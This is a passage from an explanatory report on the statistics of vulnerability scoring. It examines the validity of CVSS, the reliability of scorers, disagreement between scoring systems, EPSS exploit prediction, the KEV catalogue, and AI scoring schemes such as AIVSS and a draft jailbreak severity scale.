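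The useful test of a formula is whether its users can answer their question with its output. Bitsight's *CVSS Is a Little Bit of Risk* takes a similar approach, examining how closely CVSS correlates with risk rather than whether it is a measure of risk. Researchers can also avoid arithmetic on ordered labels by using methods designed for ordered categories. *A robust statistical framework for cyber-vulnerability prioritisation under partial information* (2023), for instance, uses a form of regression suited to ordinal risk ratings.

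### NIST's test of the formula

Mell and colleagues supplied part of the evidence the Carnegie Mellon group had asked for by testing whether scores from the version 3 formula match the judgments of the people who maintain CVSS. Spring was the report's second author and one of its 12 experts, all members of the CVSS committee.

The experts judged 66 vectors, which together covered 90% of the vulnerabilities in the national database. A program showed them two vectors at a time, and they said whether one was more severe, much more severe, or equal to the other. They were told to use their own opinion and ignore the existing scores. The program used their answers to sort all 66 vectors by severity. Each expert took between 43 minutes and about eight hours.

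One expert's ranking disagreed with the others on 82% of pairs. This expert had used the tool backwards, and the researchers reversed the answers after checking with the expert. After that correction, two experts gave different answers on an average of 22.5% of pairs, including 14.4% that they ranked in opposite orders.

The researchers combined the 12 rankings by vote. If one expert ranked A worse than B and another ranked B worse than A, the two votes together counted as a vote that A and B were equal. This produced a single order with 16 levels, each containing between one and 12 vectors.

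An order has no scores of its own, so the researchers next looked for a set of scores that fitted the experts' order and lay as close as possible to the CVSS scores. They started with the median CVSS score of each level's vectors and adjusted it where necessary to keep the levels in order. They then measured how far the actual CVSS scores were from this set.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average distance | 0.13 points |
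| Largest distance, using a second set of scores chosen to keep it small | 0.40 points |
| Vectors in the same severity band as the experts' order implies | 65 of 66 |

The one exception scored 6.8 (Medium), but the experts' order implied 7.2 (High). The average hardly changed when the researchers left out one expert at a time. The largest distance was less stable, at 0.52 points on average with 11 experts.

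This is good evidence that the formula ranks common types of vulnerability roughly as its maintainers would. The 66 vectors tested included those of both flaws in the earlier comparison of weights. The test left out the other 2,430 vectors with a score above zero, but they account for only a tenth of published vulnerabilities.

The small distances are less impressive than they look, because the comparison scores themselves came from CVSS. If the experts had said only that A is worse than B and B is worse than C, CVSS scores of 9.8, 7.5 and 7.3 would match that order perfectly, but so would 9.8, 9.7 and 1.6. The experts' "much more severe" answers rule out some sets of scores, but the study mainly tested the order of the scores and provides little evidence about the gaps between them.

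Mell and colleagues agree that "such math is invalid in most cases" and defend the formula only for ranking vulnerabilities. By that reasoning, a security team may fix a vulnerability scored 9.8 before one scored 7.5, but it may not average the two scores or report that fixing the first removed 2.3 points more danger than fixing the second would.

The study also did not test whether the maintainers are right. It compared CVSS with the opinions of 12 people who knew the standard well, and used no data on attacks or losses. A formula could match their opinions exactly and still be a poor guide to risk, as Allodi and Massacci's results suggest.

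### How version 4.0 replaced the formula

Version 4.0 starts with the experts' ranking instead of trying to recover it from an equation. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) outlines the method:

1. The designers sorted about 15 million possible vectors into 270 groups of similar severity.
2. Experts compared vectors representing the groups, and the designers calculated an order from their answers.
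3. Experts decided where in that order each band should begin, so that "High" would mean roughly what it had meant in version 3.
4. The designers spread the groups in each band over the scores available there.

To score a new vulnerability, a calculator finds its group and looks up the group's score in a table. It then subtracts a small amount if the vulnerability is less severe than the worst in its group.

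The gap between two scores can change a lot from one version to the next, so it is not a reliable measure of how much worse one flaw is than another. In version 3.1, the flaw with three Low impacts scores 7.3 and Heartbleed's combination of answers scores 7.5. With the equivalent answers in version 4.0, and no damage to other systems, they score 6.9 and 8.7. The order is the same, but the gap has grown from 0.2 to 1.8 and the flaws are now in different severity bands.

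The new method resolves most of the 2018 objection because the main part of the score no longer depends on weights for individual answers. The deduction still counts how many steps a vulnerability is below the worst case and treats those steps as equal in size, but this should do little harm because the deduction is meant to be smaller than the uncertainty in the ranking.

A harder problem is that the output is still a number with a decimal place, and people will go on averaging it. The number is optional, though. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4* implementation uses the same groups in a series of decision tables and gives only the severity band.

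### Risk matrices

Organisations often combine a severity band with a second ordered label for likelihood. They put one on each axis of a grid, called a risk matrix, and colour the cells from green to red. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that the objection to arithmetic on ordered labels also applies to these matrices, even though they involve no visible arithmetic.

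Suppose a company calls any likelihood under 10% "low" and any loss under $1 million "small". A flaw with a 9% chance of causing a $900,000 loss has a low likelihood and a small loss, so it goes in the green cell of the grid. A flaw with an 11% chance of causing a $10,000 loss has a high likelihood and a small loss, so it goes in a yellow cell. The green flaw has an expected loss of $81,000, compared with $1,100 for the yellow flaw.

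Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than random choice when common events tend to be mild and severe events tend to be rare. In one example, likelihood and loss each run from 0 to 1, are split into low and high at 0.5, and always add up to 0.75. An event with a likelihood of 0.6 and a loss of 0.15 is rated medium, and its risk (likelihood times loss) is 0.09. An event with 0.375 for both is rated low, but its risk is 0.14. Every event rated low carries at least as much risk as any event rated medium, so setting priorities by the matrix is worse than tossing a coin.

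A risk matrix can separate the largest risks from the smallest if its dividing lines are in sensible places and probability and loss tend to rise together. But a user can't tell from the colours whether those conditions hold. If the company has the percentages and dollar amounts, it would do better to multiply them and skip the matrix.

### Using a CVSS score as an ingredient

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has carried the arithmetic over to AI. Its Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) rates flaws in AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or a company's email. Version 0.5, a draft from 2025, works in three steps:

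1. Start with the flaw's CVSS base score.
2. Rate the agent on ten factors, such as how independently it acts and whether it keeps a memory. Each factor gets 0, 0.5 or 1, and the sum is a second score out of 10.
3. Average the two scores, then multiply by a factor that depends on whether attackers are known to be using the flaw.

The ten factors cover useful information that CVSS leaves out, but the way the draft combines them is a problem. Adding the factors assumes that memory matters as much as independence, and that the step from 0 to 0.5 is the same size for both. Averaging the total with the CVSS score then assumes that one point of CVSS severity equals one point of agent behaviour. Mell and colleagues' defence applies only to ranking vulnerabilities by their CVSS scores, so it doesn't cover this combined score.

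Averaging can also make a flaw look less serious because of the agent's features, even though the draft presents those features as adding to the danger. A flaw with a CVSS base score of 9.3 is Critical. If it occurs in a simple agent that scores 3 on the ten factors, the average is 6.15, which would be Medium on the CVSS scale. A team that compared AIVSS scores with ordinary CVSS scores could leave the flaw until later because it was in an AI agent.

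Shaffer and Voicu (2026), in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, criticise CVSS for doing arithmetic on ordinal inputs, but they do the same in their own model. Security experts judge how well a company's defences work and rate their own expertise on an ordered scale. The model then multiplies by the expertise ratings to give some experts more influence. Shaffer and Voicu admit that this is also invalid and call it a "practical compromise".

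Their compromise does less damage than the one in AIVSS. The model combines the experts' estimates with and without the expertise ratings, and uses whichever result makes the defences look weakest. A badly chosen rating can therefore make the company more cautious than it needs to be, but it can't make the defences look stronger than they would if every expert counted equally. Designers of an AI cyber score could similarly recalculate it using several sets of weights that keep the labels in order. If the ranking changes, they could publish the affected items as tied.

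## Disagreement between scorers and between scoring systems

A CVSS score is calculated from an analyst's answers to a set of questions. The score often depends on who is answering, although FIRST intends scoring to be "agnostic to the individual and their organization".

### Reliability, agreement and validity

- Reliability is whether a flaw gets the same score from different people, or from the same person on different days.
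- Agreement between systems is whether two scoring systems put the same flaws in a similar order.
- Validity is whether a score tracks what it is supposed to measure.

A score can be reliable without being valid. If analysts rated each flaw by the number of words in its CVE entry, they would all agree, but the ratings would be useless. An unreliable score can't be very valid, though, because it partly reflects the scorer rather than the flaw. Allodi and Massacci's comparison of CVSS scores with real attacks tested whether the scores were valid as a measure of risk.

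### How 196 people scored the same flaws

The most detailed evidence on reliability comes from Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*. They surveyed 196 active CVSS users online. Respondents averaged 6.5 years of experience with CVSS, and half rated their own expertise in version 3.1 as advanced or expert. Each scored four of eight real vulnerabilities from short written descriptions.

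The researchers didn't pick the eight at random. They asked experienced users which questions cause arguments, and then looked for common types of flaw that raise those questions:

- Two were cases of cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in a visitor's browser. In reflected XSS, the victim has to click on a specially made link. In stored XSS, the code sits on the site and runs for anyone who opens the page.
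- One was an SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a request to a website.
- Two let an attacker run code by means of a malicious PDF, one in Adobe Acrobat and one in the Google Chrome browser.
- One was in a banking app that did not check the identity of the server, so an attacker positioned between the phone and the bank could pose as the bank.
- Two were missing precautions, which make other attacks easier but do no damage by themselves. One product revealed its web server version, and another lacked a setting called HTTPOnly, which stops scripts from reading login cookies.

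The table shows how scorers split on one disputed question for five of these flaws. The last column shows the scores the version 3.1 formula gives for the published answers when only the disputed answer is changed.

| Flaw | Disputed question | Split | Published score | Score with the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Acrobat | Is the attack local or over the network? | About 60% local, 40% network | 7.8 (High) | 8.8 (High) |
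| Google Chrome | Is the attack local or over the network? | About 70% network, 30% local | 8.8 (High) | 7.8 (High) |
| Reflected XSS | Must a user do something? | 76% yes, 24% no | 6.1 (Medium) | 7.2 (High) |
| Stored XSS | Must a user do something? | 58% yes, 42% no | 5.4 (Medium) | 6.4 (Medium) |
| SQL injection | Does the damage extend beyond the vulnerable component? | About 60% no, 40% yes | 7.2 (High) | 9.1 (Critical) |

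FIRST's documents answer these questions. Under their guidance, the Acrobat flaw is local because another program fetches the PDF and Acrobat only opens it, whereas Chrome can load the file from the network itself. For stored XSS, the victim's visit to the page counts as user interaction. Many scorers did not know this guidance or reasoned differently.

Scorers did worst on Scope, the CVSS question about whether damage extends beyond the vulnerable component. They split about 60 to 40 in favour of "Unchanged" on all five flaws that Wunder and colleagues examined for Scope, but the official answer is "Changed" for the two XSS flaws and "Unchanged" for the other three. Because the split was about the same whichever answer was right, the scorers' answers contained almost no information about the flaw. One participant compared asking ten people about Scope to tossing a coin ten times.

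Wunder and colleagues measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and about 0 if the answers vary as much as random ones would. It was below 0.1 for Scope on every flaw, and 0.02 for the user question on stored XSS. It was 0.75 for Attack Vector on the banking app, even though about 60% answered "Network" and nearly 30% "Adjacent", meaning a nearby network. The coefficient treats the options as equally spaced points on a line, so it counts a disagreement between neighbouring options as small. Wunder and colleagues point out this effect, which again comes from doing arithmetic on ordered labels.

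Identical scores can also hide disagreement. For stored XSS, a scorer who answers "user must act" and "Changed" gets 5.4, and so does one who answers "no user action" and "Unchanged". Only their vectors would show that they disagree on both questions. The other two combinations give 4.6 and 6.4.

Years of using CVSS had no measurable effect on how many answers were correct, but people who consulted the official documents during scoring did better. About 30% of participants had never read them. All the personal factors together explained only 12% of the variation, which suggests that the questions and the documentation cause most of the errors.

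Scorers made a different sort of error on the two missing precautions. Under the specification, a flaw that does no damage should get a severity of None, but only 9% of scorers gave that rating to the revealed version number and 7% to the missing cookie setting. Most rated the revealed version number Medium, so agreement on that flaw would not show that the rating was correct. One participant described arbitrarily choosing "Physical" as the attack vector to force the score down to Low. A scorer who does this has already decided how severe the flaw is and uses the formula only to turn that opinion into a number.

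These results probably overstate how much published scores vary. The researchers looked for disputed cases, and participants worked alone from a brief description. Participants said that an average of about ten people are involved in an assessment at work, and 55% said that colleagues always or often review their scores. On the other hand, the typical assessment takes five minutes, and the flaws included examples of the three types ranked most dangerous on a widely used industry list.

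Version 4.0 changed two of the three disputed metrics. The security company Sophos's list of the new metrics does not include Scope, and scorers instead rate damage to other systems separately. The list also divides user action into none, passive and active. Both changes address complaints from the survey, but Wunder and colleagues tested version 3.1, so their figures can't show whether the changes worked.

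### The same people, nine months later

Participants also disagreed with their own earlier scores. Nine months after the first survey, 59 of them rescored two of their original vulnerabilities, mixed in with two that were new to them. For 68% of these participants, the severity rating changed on at least one of the two original vulnerabilities.

| Flaw | People who scored it again | Same severity | Lower | Higher |
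|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored XSS | 32 | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Revealed version number | 32 | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Adobe Acrobat | 27 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing cookie setting | 27 | 12 | 8 | 7 |

Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 (43%) changed. This figure is better than the 68% for judging a single score, because the 68% counts people, and each person had two chances to change. Of the changed ratings, 27 went up and 24 went down. This nearly even split looks more like noise than like participants learning something or becoming more cautious, which would probably have moved most of the changed ratings in one direction.

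The participants were volunteers, and half of the flaws they rescored were the missing precautions, which don't fit CVSS well. But the problem also affects the people who maintain the standard. One of the 12 experts in Mell and colleagues' test repeated the exercise and contradicted their own first answers on 27.9% of pairs.

### Experts compared with official scores

Hannes Holm and Khalid Afridi had earlier compared users' scores with official ones in *An expert-based investigation of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2015). According to Wunder and colleagues' summary, 384 participants each used CVSS version 2 to score ten vulnerabilities from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Three were the same for everyone, and seven were drawn at random. In 38% of the evaluations, the severity the participant assigned differed from the database's.

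The seven flaws were drawn at random rather than chosen for being hard to score, so these results are a useful check on the later survey. They suggest that disagreement is common for ordinary vulnerabilities too.

But 38% is not an error rate for either the participants or the database, because some of the difference may come from policy. According to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, the database's analysts assume the worst case when a vendor withholds details. Pete Allor, the Red Hat director quoted by CyberScoop, complained that they were scoring "everything globally at its worst case". Someone who knows the product well may therefore give a lower score without either side making a mistake. Adding more scorers would average out random errors but wouldn't remove a difference in policy.

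### Four systems and 600 vulnerabilities

Even if everyone applied CVSS in the same way, a company could get a different answer by using another system. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, compared four systems on 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed in its monthly patch releases from April to July 2024:

- CVSS, with base scores assigned by Microsoft.
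- EPSS, which estimates the probability of exploitation in the next 30 days. It had scores for only 458 of the 600 on the day the researchers chose.
- SSVC, in the US government's version, which recommends one of four actions from "Track" to "Act". The research team worked through the decision tree themselves, three times for each flaw, because one answer depends on how important the affected system is to the organisation and the public.
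- The Exploitability Index, a tool by two of the study's own authors. It combines a neural network's reading of the flaw's description with the product's history of exploited flaws. Microsoft has an unrelated index of the same name.

One of their measures was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose two people each label 90% of flaws "low" and the rest "high", at random. They can be expected to agree on 82% of flaws (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa subtracts this expected agreement from the observed agreement, then divides the difference by its largest possible value, which here is 18 percentage points. In this example, agreement of 82% gives a kappa of 0, 91% gives 0.5, and 100% gives 1.

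Between the different systems, kappa ranged from −0.01 to 0.03, so there was practically no agreement beyond chance. This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks, because kappa depends on how the scores are binned. Koscinski and colleagues cut each system's range into equal bins, four for comparisons that involved SSVC and ten for the others. More than half of the flaws fell into CVSS's top three occupied bins, while only four flaws fell into EPSS's top three. Two systems with such different distributions could rank the flaws identically and still put nearly all of them in different bins.

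Rank correlation is a fairer test because it compares only how the systems order vulnerabilities. CVSS correlated weakly to moderately with both EPSS and the Exploitability Index, and those two correlated weakly with each other. The rankings were therefore somewhat similar, but not enough for one system to replace another.

The lists of top priorities also differed, with only five vulnerabilities appearing in the top 100 of all four systems. Ties made even a single list hard to use. A request for the top 20 by CVSS would have returned 198 vulnerabilities, because so many tied with the one in 20th place.

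### When systems should agree

Koscinski and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the lack of a "shared conceptual model of vulnerability risk". CVSS measures how dangerous a flaw is, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to use it soon, and SSVC recommends what to do now. They warn against averaging the results, which could amplify noise.

CVSS measures severity and EPSS estimates the likelihood of exploitation, so low agreement between them is not a defect. If they always ranked flaws in the same order, one of them would be redundant. Flaw A in the earlier example had a base score of 9.8 and a 0.1% chance of exploitation within a year. Those two figures conflict only if someone reads both as measures of urgency.

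SSVC can, for good reason, give different recommendations for the same flaw. When the team changed only the answer about the affected system's importance, the three sets of recommendations agreed weakly. The decision tree's designers intended this, since a hospital and a video game company should sometimes get different advice about the same flaw.

The weak correlation between EPSS and the Exploitability Index is harder to excuse because both are supposed to indicate how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. EPSS has a 30-day window and the index has no stated period, which could account for some differences, but two good measures of nearly the same thing should produce similar rankings. At least one of them probably did poorly on these flaws, and finding out which requires data on real attacks.

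When two scores conflict, it is therefore useful to ask whether their designers were trying to measure the same thing. The same question applies to AI cyber scores. There is reason to expect agreement between two rankings of the same models by hacking ability, but not between a ranking of models by hacking ability and a ranking of jailbreaks by severity.

### Scores near the edge of a band

Small differences in scores have large effects when a rule depends on the severity band. Critical starts at 9.0, so a flaw that scores 8.9 is High.

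The CVSS specification's tolerance of 0.5 points makes the High label on an 8.9 doubtful. The formula could miss the experts' band by that much, so the experts may have called the flaw High, or they may have called it Critical and the formula scored it slightly too low. Mell and colleagues measured a largest miss of only 0.2 points for common vectors, but that still leaves an 8.9 in doubt. Neither figure gives the probability that the label is wrong.

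The High band contains 20 possible scores, from 7.0 to 8.9. An error of half a point could move ten of them into another band, because 7.0 to 7.4 could become Medium and 8.5 to 8.9 could become Critical. An error of a full point could move all 20.

Scorers' results can easily differ by a full point. In the first table, changing the answer to one question moved the scores by 1.0 to 1.9 points, several times the formula's error. Suppose a company patches Critical flaws within a week and High ones within a month. If scorers disagreed only about Scope, about 40% of them would rate the SQL injection flaw Critical, to be patched within a week, and the rest would rate it High, to be patched within a month.

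The payment card threshold of 4 has the same problem. The national database scored the missing cookie setting 6.1, which fails, but a scorer who follows the specification's rule about flaws that do no damage would pass it with a score of 0.0.

Scorers can still disagree about borderline cases when a decision tree replaces numbers. Spring and colleagues argued that numbers are more useful when people agree on how to measure, which they said was not yet true of vulnerabilities, and they wanted decisions to be "distinct and crisp". But people using a tree still have to judge, for example, whether an attacker would gain "partial" or "total" control of the software, and two people who answer differently can get different recommendations. The tree does make it easier to find where they disagreed.

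### What designers of expert-judged scores should publish

Any score that depends on expert judgement should come with figures on how often independent scorers agree. CVSS was in use for years before outside researchers measured this, and by then companies and regulators had built rules around it. A useful test would have these features:

- Several people score the same cases without seeing each other's answers. They include people who did not help to design the scale.
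- The cases include ordinary ones as well as ones that are known to be difficult.
- The designers report agreement on each question and on the final level, with a correction for chance.
- Some scorers repeat the exercise after a few months.
- If a particular level triggers an action, the designers report how often scorers land on different sides of it.

Such a test would not establish validity, but it would show which questions need rewriting before anyone relies on the answers.

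So far there is little data on how closely scorers agree when they use the AI schemes. Irregular acknowledges that experts may give the same task different SOLVE scores. Anthropic published its draft of CJS, the scale for jailbreaks, without any figures on agreement between scorers. Such figures matter because Anthropic wants the scale to let developers and governments discuss jailbreaks "in consistent terms".

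Scorers using CJS could disagree at several points. They rate a jailbreak on four scales, and the sum gives a provisional level from 0 to 4. One scale is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, which depends on what the scorer knows about those tools. If that rating is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, so a disagreement between 0 and 1 on this scale can matter more than any other. Anthropic also intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, so even a one-level disagreement is large.

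Scorers may then raise the final level at their discretion, but they may not lower it. This protects against underrating a dangerous jailbreak. It also means that a colleague can correct a provisional level that is too low but not one that is too high. If both errors are equally common, the published levels will be too high on average.

CJS is an early draft, and Anthropic has asked for criticism, so there is still time to test whether scorers agree. Anthropic and its partners could remove the scores from the draft's worked examples, send the descriptions to people who had no part in writing the rubric, and publish how often the levels match.

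## Estimating the probability that a vulnerability will be exploited

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses a computer model, rather than human scorers, to estimate the probability that a vulnerability will be exploited. Anyone with records of attacks can later check whether it was. FIRST hosts the group that develops EPSS, and the scores are free.

### What EPSS predicts

An EPSS score is the probability that sensors will detect at least one attempt to exploit a particular CVE, anywhere in the world, in the next 30 days. A score of 0.05 means a 5% chance.

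*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version in detail. The paper counts any recorded attempt as exploitation, even if the attempt failed or the target did not have the flaw. The records come from honeypots, which are decoy machines that defenders put online, and from intrusion detection systems, which look for signs of known attacks. Between July 2016 and December 2022, these sensors recorded attempts on 12,243 vulnerabilities, or 6.4% of all vulnerabilities published by then.

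The model works as follows:

1. The developers collect facts about every CVE that might help to predict attacks. Version 3 used 1,477 of them, including the vendor's name, the flaw's age, words in its description, mentions on Twitter and whether anyone had published exploit code.
2. They match the facts as they stood on past dates with the attacks that sensors recorded afterwards.
3. A machine-learning program finds combinations of facts that tended to come before attacks.
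4. Each day, the model applies those patterns to the latest facts and gives every published CVE a new probability.

The model's inputs include the answers to the CVSS questions but not the CVSS formula. Each possible answer is a separate yes-or-no input, so the model needs no preset distance between "Low" and "High". Published exploit code had more influence on the model's scores than any other group of inputs.

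### From a spreadsheet to a daily forecast

The first version of EPSS was much simpler than later ones. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) estimated the probability that attackers would exploit a vulnerability within 12 months of its publication. It used data on 25,159 vulnerabilities, of which attackers had exploited 921.

The model used logistic regression, in which each feature of a flaw multiplies the odds of exploitation by a fixed amount. Published exploit code multiplied the odds by about 4.5, and a flaw in a Microsoft product had about 11.5 times the odds of an otherwise identical flaw from a vendor that the model did not weight separately. If a flaw with neither feature had a 1% chance of exploitation, exploit code would raise that to about 4%, and both features together would raise it to about 34%. The model had only 16 features,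 so anyone could calculate a score in a spreadsheet.

Users found 12-month forecasts too long, because they were usually deciding what to patch in the next few weeks. Version 2, released in February 2022, switched to 30-day forecasts, updated daily. It also replaced the regression with gradient-boosted trees, a series of decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. This method can learn, for example, that a feature matters for one vendor's products but not for another's. But its scores are harder to explain, and organisations can no longer calculate scores for unpublished flaws.

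Version 3 followed in March 2023. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, version 3's accuracy fell slightly over the next two years. Version 4 added detections of malicious software and data from individual computers, which brought the number of vulnerabilities with recorded attacks to about 12,000 a month.

Version 5, the current version, came out on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* compares it with version 4 on how well each ranks exploited flaws above the rest, using data from 4 May 2026. A random ranking would score about 0.025 and a perfect one 1. Version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633. Empirical Security trains and runs the model and sells support for it, so these are the developer's own results.

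### Calibration, coverage and efficiency

Three measures describe how well such a model works:

- Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match what happens. If 1,000 flaws each have a score of 0.10, sensors should detect attacks on about 100 of them in the next 30 days.
- Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that a patching strategy fixes. Machine-learning researchers call it recall, and it is the same as the sensitivity that Allodi and Massacci measured.
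- Efficiency is the share of patched flaws that attackers exploited. The technical term is precision.

A model can be calibrated and still not help defenders choose what to patch. If attackers exploit 4% of flaws each month, a model that gives every flaw a score of 0.04 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't rank any flaw above another.

To test version 3, Jacobs and colleagues trained it on data up to the end of October 2022, scored every CVE as of 1 December, and compared the scores with attacks over the next 30 days. The predicted and observed frequencies matched closely.

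They also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an attack, 0 for none). EPSS scored 0.0162, which they call "objectively very low", but a low Brier score is easy to get when events are rare. Sensors detected attacks on about 4% of CVEs that month, so giving every CVE a probability of 4% would have scored about 0.04. EPSS's score was about 60% lower.

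### EPSS compared with patching by CVSS score

The same test compared several patching strategies. "Workload" here is the share of all published CVEs that a strategy would require someone to patch.

| Strategy | Workload | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 9.1 or more | About 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS version 3, same workload | About 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| EPSS version 3, score of 0.36 or more | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |

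Patching every flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more would have covered 82.1% of the exploited flaws, but it would have meant patching 58.1% of all CVEs, or about 110,000 flaws. An EPSS cut-off of 0.088 would have given almost the same coverage by patching 7.3% of CVEs, or just under 14,000.

EPSS did far better than CVSS, but the efficiency figures in the table overstate its advantage. If two strategies patch the same number of flaws from the same list, the one that catches 2.7 times as many exploited flaws must also be 2.7 times as efficient. In the first two rows, coverage differs by a factor of 2.7 but efficiency by a factor of 4, so the figures can't describe the same list. The EPSS figures imply that attackers exploited about 4% of the flaws, and the CVSS figures imply 2.7%. The lists probably differ because the national database had version 3 CVSS scores for only 118,087 of the 192,035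 flaws, most of them newer ones.

Empirical Security repeated the comparison for EPSS version 4 with about 239,000 CVEs, using the most recent CVSS score available for each. A CVSS cut-off of 7.0 had a workload of 50.7%, coverage of 74.6% and efficiency of about 6%. At roughly the same coverage, EPSS had a workload of 6% and efficiency of 47%.

### A company with 10,000 open vulnerabilities

Suppose a company has 10,000 unpatched vulnerabilities, in the same mix as the whole CVE catalogue, and that attackers somewhere will try to exploit 400 of them in the next 30 days. The version 4 figures then give these approximate results:

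| | CVSS score of 7.0 or more | EPSS with similar coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws to patch | 5,070 | 600 |
| Exploited flaws that the company fixes | 300 | 280 |
| Exploited flaws that it leaves open | 100 | 120 |
| Patches for flaws that nobody exploits that month | 4,770 | 320 |

An earlier study of hundreds of companies, which Jacobs and colleagues cite, found that the typical company fixes about 15.5% of its open vulnerabilities in a month. At that rate, this company could fix everything on the EPSS list in under two weeks. The CVSS list would take more than three months, and the 30-day forecast would be out of date by then.

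The company could also use its remaining capacity to go further down the EPSS list. How far to go depends on its budget and on how much it would lose in an attack.

A company should revisit its cut-off periodically. Empirical Security's *EPSS* notes that the coverage at a given score changed between versions 3 and 4, probably because the data on attacks had changed. Individual scores can also jump. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213* reports that the flaw's score rose from 0.04% to 0.71% on 15 June 2026, the day version 5 came out. The most likely explanation is the new model, rather than a sudden interest among attackers.

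### Why the predictions can be checked

Four features of the design make EPSS testable:

- It predicts a defined event, an attempt that a sensor detects. Two people with the same records will agree on whether the event happened.
- It has a time window. Without one, a prediction that attackers will exploit a flaw could never be wrong, since they might still do it later.
- Many outcomes are available. The developers of version 3 had 6.4 million records, each showing that sensors had detected attempts on a particular flaw on a particular day.
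- The developers can hold back recent data, train the model on older data, and see how well it would have predicted what followed.

A CVSS base score has none of these features. No observation in the following month could show that a score of 9.8 should have been 8.5. Arithmetic on EPSS scores also makes sense because they are probabilities.

The estimate is narrow because its developers chose to predict detected exploitation attempts, which sensors can count. An attempt may fail, and even a successful attack may cause little harm. Anyone who wanted a similar probability for attacks carried out with AI would first have to find an event that somebody records often enough.

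### What EPSS leaves out

FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* state that EPSS is not a complete picture of risk, because it doesn't estimate the impact of an attack or consider an organisation's systems and defences. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, explains that the probability refers to attempts on "some system in the wild", so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that a particular server has a 90% chance of being attacked. EPSS therefore covers only part of the likelihood factor in the earlier definition of risk, and none of the other factors.

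It is also trained only on attacks that somebody detected. Most sensors sit on networks that face the internet and detect only attacks that someone has programmed them to recognise. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that these sensors are poorly suited to detecting attacks on medical devices, industrial equipment or cars. For example, the data are unlikely to include attacks that use CVE-2022-37418, a flaw in the keyless entry systems of some cars, even if thieves exploit it. Such a flaw may therefore get a low score only because nobody was monitoring for attacks on it.

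The sensors can also overcount exploitation, because they don't distinguish criminals from researchers who are testing for the flaw. Jacobs and colleagues believe that researchers account for little of the activity, but they have no reliable way to measure the share.

Outsiders can't fully investigate these gaps because the companies that donate data have asked the developers not to share it, and the developers don't publish the model or its code.

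### The KEV catalogue

The US government's KEV catalogue records past exploitation instead of predicting it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains it, and federal agencies must fix the flaws in it by set deadlines. A flaw qualifies if attackers are known to have exploited it and it meets three other conditions, which Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, list:

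- It has a CVE number.
- It affects systems that the US government or critical infrastructure uses.
- There is something users can do about it, such as installing a patch.

In December 2024 the catalogue had 1,228 entries, about 0.5% of all CVEs. Flaws normally stay on such a list permanently.

As VulnCheck's figures suggested, the catalogue omits many exploited flaws. In the December 2022 test by Jacobs and colleagues, a company that patched only the flaws in the catalogue would have achieved 53.2% efficiency but only 5.9% coverage. Patching only the flaws with a ready-made exploit in Metasploit, a popular toolkit for security testers, would have done better on both measures, with 60.5% efficiency and 14.9% coverage.

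This comparison is a little unfair to CISA, which never meant its catalogue to include everything the sensors detect. The sensors count failed attempts and cover products that the US government doesn't use. But a private company that treats the catalogue as a complete list of dangerous flaws will miss most of the ones that attackers are targeting.

### Warning before the first known attack

The KEV catalogue can also help show whether EPSS gives early warning. In their 2025 comparison of scoring systems, Koscinski and colleagues took all 1,226 flaws then in the catalogue and looked up each one's EPSS score at the start of each month until CISA added it.

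| Highest EPSS score before the flaw entered the catalogue | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 244 | 19.9% |
| Below 0.5 | 707 | 57.7% |
| No score | 275 | 22.4% |

Only 102 flaws ever reached 0.9. Koscinski and colleagues concluded that EPSS may not be a reliable predictor of exploitation.

Some of this was unavoidable. Risk Based Prioritization's *Applying EPSS to your environment* points out that EPSS can't score a flaw that attackers exploit before it has a CVE number. Monthly snapshots could also miss a short rise in the score, and some of the scores came from the two weaker early versions of EPSS.

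A cut-off of 0.5 is also a strict test. When an event is rare, a well-calibrated model should seldom give it a probability above one half. A weather forecaster who predicts a 10% chance of a storm on each of 100 days, and sees ten storms, is well calibrated without ever having called a storm likely. In the 2022 test, a cut-off of 0.088 covered 82% of exploited flaws. Koscinski and colleagues' results start at 0.5, so they don't show how many of the catalogue's flaws would have passed a cut-off that a company might actually use.

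They also observe that CVSS gave high scores to more of the exploited flaws than EPSS did. Of the 13 Microsoft flaws in their sample that were in the catalogue, 12 had CVSS scores of 7.0 or above, while only one had an EPSS score above 0.1. But CVSS also gave high scores to most of the flaws that were not in the catalogue, so a high score was little use as a warning.

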